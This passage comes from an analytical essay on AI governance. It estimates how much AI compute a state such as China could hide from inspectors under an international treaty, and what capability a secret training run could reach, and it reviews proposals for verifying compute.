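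The next table converts these figures into shares. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, gives China 8% of the world total in the scenario before the deal, and the table uses that figure. The United States has 80%.

| Hidden stock | H100e | Share of world's AI compute | Share of China's AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
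| Scenario's branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 3% |
| Median | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 9% |
| High end of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 18% |

The deal comes after the start of 2029, when the world would have more chips. If the median is about 0.37%, midway between the two ends of the range on a logarithmic scale, the team must have assumed a total of about 400 million H100e, which would put the high end at 5.6 million.

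Alexander writes that the team expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips. That is about 100% minus the high-end estimate of hidden compute, 1.4%, so it describes a case near the worst, and the median case is better. He then infers that the United States could be confident of having 98.5% of China's chips under audit. This doesn't follow, because the 1.4% is a share of the world's compute, and China holds only a small part of that. Hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding about 18% of China's, so inspectors could be confident of finding only about 82% of Chinese chips.

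The interval also depends on the United States carrying out its policies competently. That assumption may be generous, since Nvidia needed more than one round of warehouse visits to account for the chips of a single company, Megaspeed. IFP estimates that smuggled chips already make up about 22% of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies. Hiding 9% of the national stock would therefore have some precedent, though those smugglers never had to hide from inspectors inside China.

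### Power, replacements and people

If the diverted chips were H100s, 1.5 million H100e would draw about 2.5 gigawatts, including losses. If chips' energy efficiency keeps improving about 1.6-fold each year, the same computing power would need about 600 megawatts by 2029, and the branch's 500,000 H100e would need about 200 megawatts. A state could spread either load over many existing data centers.

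Replacing worn-out chips would be harder, because auditors would be in every known factory, though a secret factory would evade them. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* quotes a Reuters report that former engineers of the Dutch company ASML had built a prototype in China of the most advanced type of lithography machine, and that Beijing wanted working chips from it by 2028. Chipmaking takes thousands of steps and many specialized suppliers, so a whole hidden supply chain is much less plausible than a hidden stockpile.

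The staff would have to keep quiet for many years. With 150 insiders and the invented leak rate of 1% a year each, a leak within ten years is practically certain. At the rate implied by the Soviet biological weapons program, about 0.006%, the chance is 9%. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the true one for AI researchers, and this uncertainty alone could change the result from near-certain exposure to probable concealment.

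In the comments under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the team gives an overall estimate of about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts before 2040 without detection, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade by then. So the team thinks the treaty is much more likely to fail openly than through cheating.

The team's confidence that no covert project would remain by 2040 rests partly on technology that doesn't exist yet, such as reliable lie detectors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the team, puts the probability of such lie detectors in this scenario at about two thirds. The team thinks a project of this size would probably be discovered even without them.

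### Why the hidden project would take a decade

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement was baffled that the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. In the scenario, the pause takes full effect in early 2030, about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. In the covert branch, the project reaches superintelligence around 2044.

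The team answered that compute drives progress and the project has very little of it. In the comments under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a team member put the gap at about thirtyfold compared with the leading companies before the deal. According to Forethought, the team also estimates that ten times as much compute would make an AI-driven research boom about five times faster. Since 5 is about 10^0.7, that gives a rough rule:

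**slowdown = (leader's compute ÷ hidden compute)^0.7**

A thirtyfold gap gives a slowdown of about 11, so a year's work for a leading company would take the project 11 years, which is close to the branch's timeline. If the gap is measured against the branch's 500,000 H100e, the leading company had 15 million. By the same rule, a project with the median 1.5 million H100e would then take only five years, and one with 2.8 million about three. If the gap is measured against the median, the median project takes 11 years and the branch's takes 23. The team's full model is more complicated, but a reassuring figure like "north of a decade", which Alexander reports for a project at the maximum, should depend heavily on how many chips the cheating state concealed.

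Chip failures would slow the project further. One reader says most AI chips probably break within about five years of use. Another notes that the leading company in *AI 2027* used 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, at 30% utilization, to develop its most advanced system. At that utilization, 500,000 H100s would need about eight and a half years to do the same work if none failed. If they failed at random and lasted five years on average, they would perform only about 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in total, so the project would never finish. With 1.5 million chips failing at the same rate, it would finish in about four years.

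### Algorithms that leak, and algorithms that need few chips

Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, partly so that nobody gains by racing to develop secret methods. A covert project could read all of this research. Plan A accepts this and therefore aims for progress to come mainly from adding chips, which a covert project can't copy.

How much the leaks would matter depends on how well regulators could hold algorithms back. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a growth rate of 1.5-fold a year for small-scale training. Ten years of public progress at that rate would make 500,000 hidden chips equivalent to about 29 million of today's. One critic of the plan doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. Halving the rate on a logarithmic scale would still make the hidden chips equivalent to about 3.8 million after ten years. That is more than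 seven times the number in the branch, enough to undo most of the thirtyfold gap's effect on the schedule.

Forethought adds that a consortium of governments would ban the most dangerous published methods, and a cheat could start using all of them at once. Davidson leans toward the reverse policy of freezing the number of chips first and letting software improve slowly. He concedes that software would leak to covert projects more easily than hardware. Better security could reduce the leaks, as could methods designed to run well only at large scale or on the legitimate developers' chips.

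Another reader fears a method so efficient that superhuman AI would run on modest hardware, which is possible in principle. By one common estimate, the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed of a single H100 at 16 bits, so 500,000 H100s would match the raw speed of half a million brains.

The team replied that such leaps are rare, and that people have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. That is fair, but the hidden project doesn't have to make the leap itself, because under Plan A everyone would be able to read about a leap made elsewhere. At the historical rate of about one large algorithmic leap every seven years, the chance of at least one more worldwide within ten years is 76%, or about 51% if the treaty halves the rate.

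### Would anyone notice the gains?

Some critics worry less about covert projects than AI Futures Project does. A commenter on its announcement argues that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of exposing such a project, at least in a world that had taken the treaty seriously enough to dismantle its chip industry. A smarter hidden AI would also need robots, factories or weapons before it could threaten anyone, and other countries would see those.

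Kokotajlo replied that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little in a world full of legal AI, but might gain a lot in a world that had shut AI down. The critic thought the opposite, because a cheat in the Plan A world could connect its secret model to legal data centers and an existing robot economy, and so would have far less to build where others could see it. The critic has a good point about speed. Forethought calculates that by 2040 the extra chips would make a research boom about 600 times faster, which could shorten it from a year to less than a day. Inspectors would then have to recognize a violation within hours.

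Leaders might also fail to recognize a violation. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares the plan with nuclear deterrence, which relies on radar that can detect a launch. Evidence of a forbidden AI advance, by contrast, would probably reach leaders as a disputed judgment by experts. The estimate of 0.1% to 1.4% has the same weakness, because it is the amount a state can hide without leaving unambiguous evidence. Ambiguous evidence might still lead to a confrontation, or leaders might ignore it for years.

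### What inspectors could detect, and how soon

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that physical inspections could locate chips immediately if states grant access to their data centers. A more technical method would have the chips send location reports that their owners couldn't fake. To judge what a data center is doing, Scher and Thiergart use pre-training compute as a stand-in for how dangerous a model is. Anthropic's small training runs make that measure less reliable.

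*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also from MIRI, turns these ideas into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit training runs by FLOP, track chips and check how they are used, and outlaw research that advances toward superintelligence. Chip tracking can do little to enforce the research ban, because researchers tested many important ideas on only a handful of chips, as Barnett's figures show.

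Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, another MIRI proposal, covers known data centers whose owners distrust their inspectors. It sketches a system that states could add to existing sites to check the work done there without exposing it. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks engineers to find its mistakes. Alexander reports that the technology Plan A needs would take one to two years to prepare. That seems optimistic, because rival states would have to trust the technology and install it in their most sensitive buildings.

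*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that such a system doesn't have to be perfect. A state that wants to keep its cheating secret will hold back if:

**chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating**

If the penalty for being caught is five times the gain from cheating, a detection rate just above 20% is enough to deter it. But a leader who believed that superintelligence would permanently decide the future might think no penalty could match the gain, and then even a 90% chance of detection might not be enough.

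*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, covers a broader range of things states might want to check. It makes pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification is and still finds workable approaches for some agreements. It finds much less promise for verifying AI in mobile devices, especially weapons, because no military wants inspectors to examine them in detail. The report predicts that research and policy work done soon will make later agreements cheaper and less risky for the states that join them.

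MIRI's researchers and Harack agree that states could check a lot at declared sites and that some preparation should start now. Their methods would reveal much less about undeclared chips. For those, even a working treaty would depend on customer records, espionage and informers, as outside estimates do today.

### A bound without a treaty

No such agreement exists in December 2026, so the rest of this calculation uses only what outsiders can see. It starts with the 3.3 million H100e that China will probably have on its soil at the end of the year. Earlier estimates of China's stock differ by at most about a factor of two, so 2.3 to 4.7 million is a reasonable range.

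The share of China's computing power that one secret project could take is much harder to estimate. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. If China has 10% to 15% of the world's, DeepSeek's 1% is about 7% to 10% of China's. The AI Futures Project argues that China could catch up by concentrating its chips better than American companies do, and a secret project is one way to concentrate them.

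The table shows four shares of the central stock, each used for a 100-day run at 35% utilization. The last two columns add a one-year lead over the best American methods, assuming efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year, the two rates that seem most useful.

| Share of China's chips | H100e | FLOP, no lead | Effective FLOP, one-year lead at 3× | Effective FLOP, one-year lead at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
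| 1% | 33,000 | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
| 3% | 100,000 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ |
| 10% | 330,000 | 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |
| 30% | 1 million | 3 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

The chip stock could be 1.4 times higher or lower, which would move each entry by less than half a row. A one-year lead at threefold growth would move each entry by a full row or more. With a 10% share and no lead, the project could do a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's, the largest in the published estimates.

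An analyst can get a single bound by giving each input a 90% range and combining the ranges on a logarithmic scale, as in the earlier calculation for one training run. Here the ranges are 2% to 20% for the share, 50 to 200 days for the length of the run and 25% to 49% for utilization. The project's methods could be anywhere from a year behind those of the best American developers to a year ahead, which is a factor of three either way at threefold annual growth.

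The middle of these ranges corresponds to a run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 210,000 H100e. If the errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that the project's effective compute is below 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With tenfold growth, the bound rises to 9.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The third column of the next table gives each input's share of the total variance, which is the square of the spread. The fourth column gives what the 95% bound would be if the analyst learned that the input was exactly in the middle of its range.

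| Input | 90% range | Share of spread, 3× growth | Bound if known (FLOP) | Share of spread, 10× growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's chip stock | 2.3–4.7 million H100e | 4% | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 2% |
| Share taken by the project | 2–20% | 41% | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 18% |
| Length of the run | 50–200 days | 15% | 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 7% |
| Utilization | 25–49% | 3% | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | 2% |
| Methods | a year behind to a year ahead | 37% | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 72% |

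A perfect count of China's chips would lower the bound by only about 3%, because analysts have already counted them well. If they had known the stock only to within tenfold either way, a perfect count would have lowered the bound much more than any other item in the table.

At threefold growth, methods contribute slightly less to the spread than the share of chips does, so both are large unknowns. But the share can't exceed 100%, and reaching that would leave every other user in the country without chips. Methods have no such physical limit, and a discovery on the scale of the Transformer would put the project far above every figure in the table.

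### Turning the bound into capability

A bound of 3.8 × 10²⁷ is about four times the compute of GPT-6 Astra's training run. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimated conversion, the extra compute would add roughly nine points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, putting the hidden model about seven months ahead of Astra. At tenfold growth it would be about a year ahead. A project in the middle of the ranges would be about three months behind Astra.

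Comparing with Astra assumes that OpenAI's methods are the best available. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than a tenth of Astra's compute, and its strongest model still ranks above Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. If the best methods are several times better than OpenAI's, a secret project could gain more by copying them, but it would also be further behind without them.

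All of these bounds are conditional on a secret project existing and doing its best. An analyst who gives that a 20% chance should put the probability of a hidden run above 3.8 × 10²⁷ at about 1%. The prior matters as much here as in the satellite example, and no public evidence is enough to determine it.

### Which inputs are judgments

The estimate of the chip stock is based on company accounts, court cases and parts counts, though the smuggled portion depends on a guess about detection rates. Known training runs support the ranges for training length and utilization. Studies have measured how fast efficiency grows, but their results differ more than tenfold.

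The share of its chips that a state hides and its lead in methods are both judgments. An analyst could point to the same data centers to defend a hidden share of 2% or 20%. Parity with the best American methods is a generous middle value for a country whose public models trail by months. The range of one year either way is a guess about how long methods stay secret.

Treating the errors as independent is also a judgment, and probably wrong. A state that gave a secret project a fifth of its chips would probably also give it the best researchers and room for large experiments, so a large share of chips would tend to come with a lead in methods. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, the bound at threefold growth rises from 3.8 × 10²⁷ to 5.3 × 10²⁷.

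A Chinese analyst who ran the same calculation on American companies would get a much looser bound. A project that used a tenth of the roughly 46 million H100e in the United States could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, 14 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's training run.
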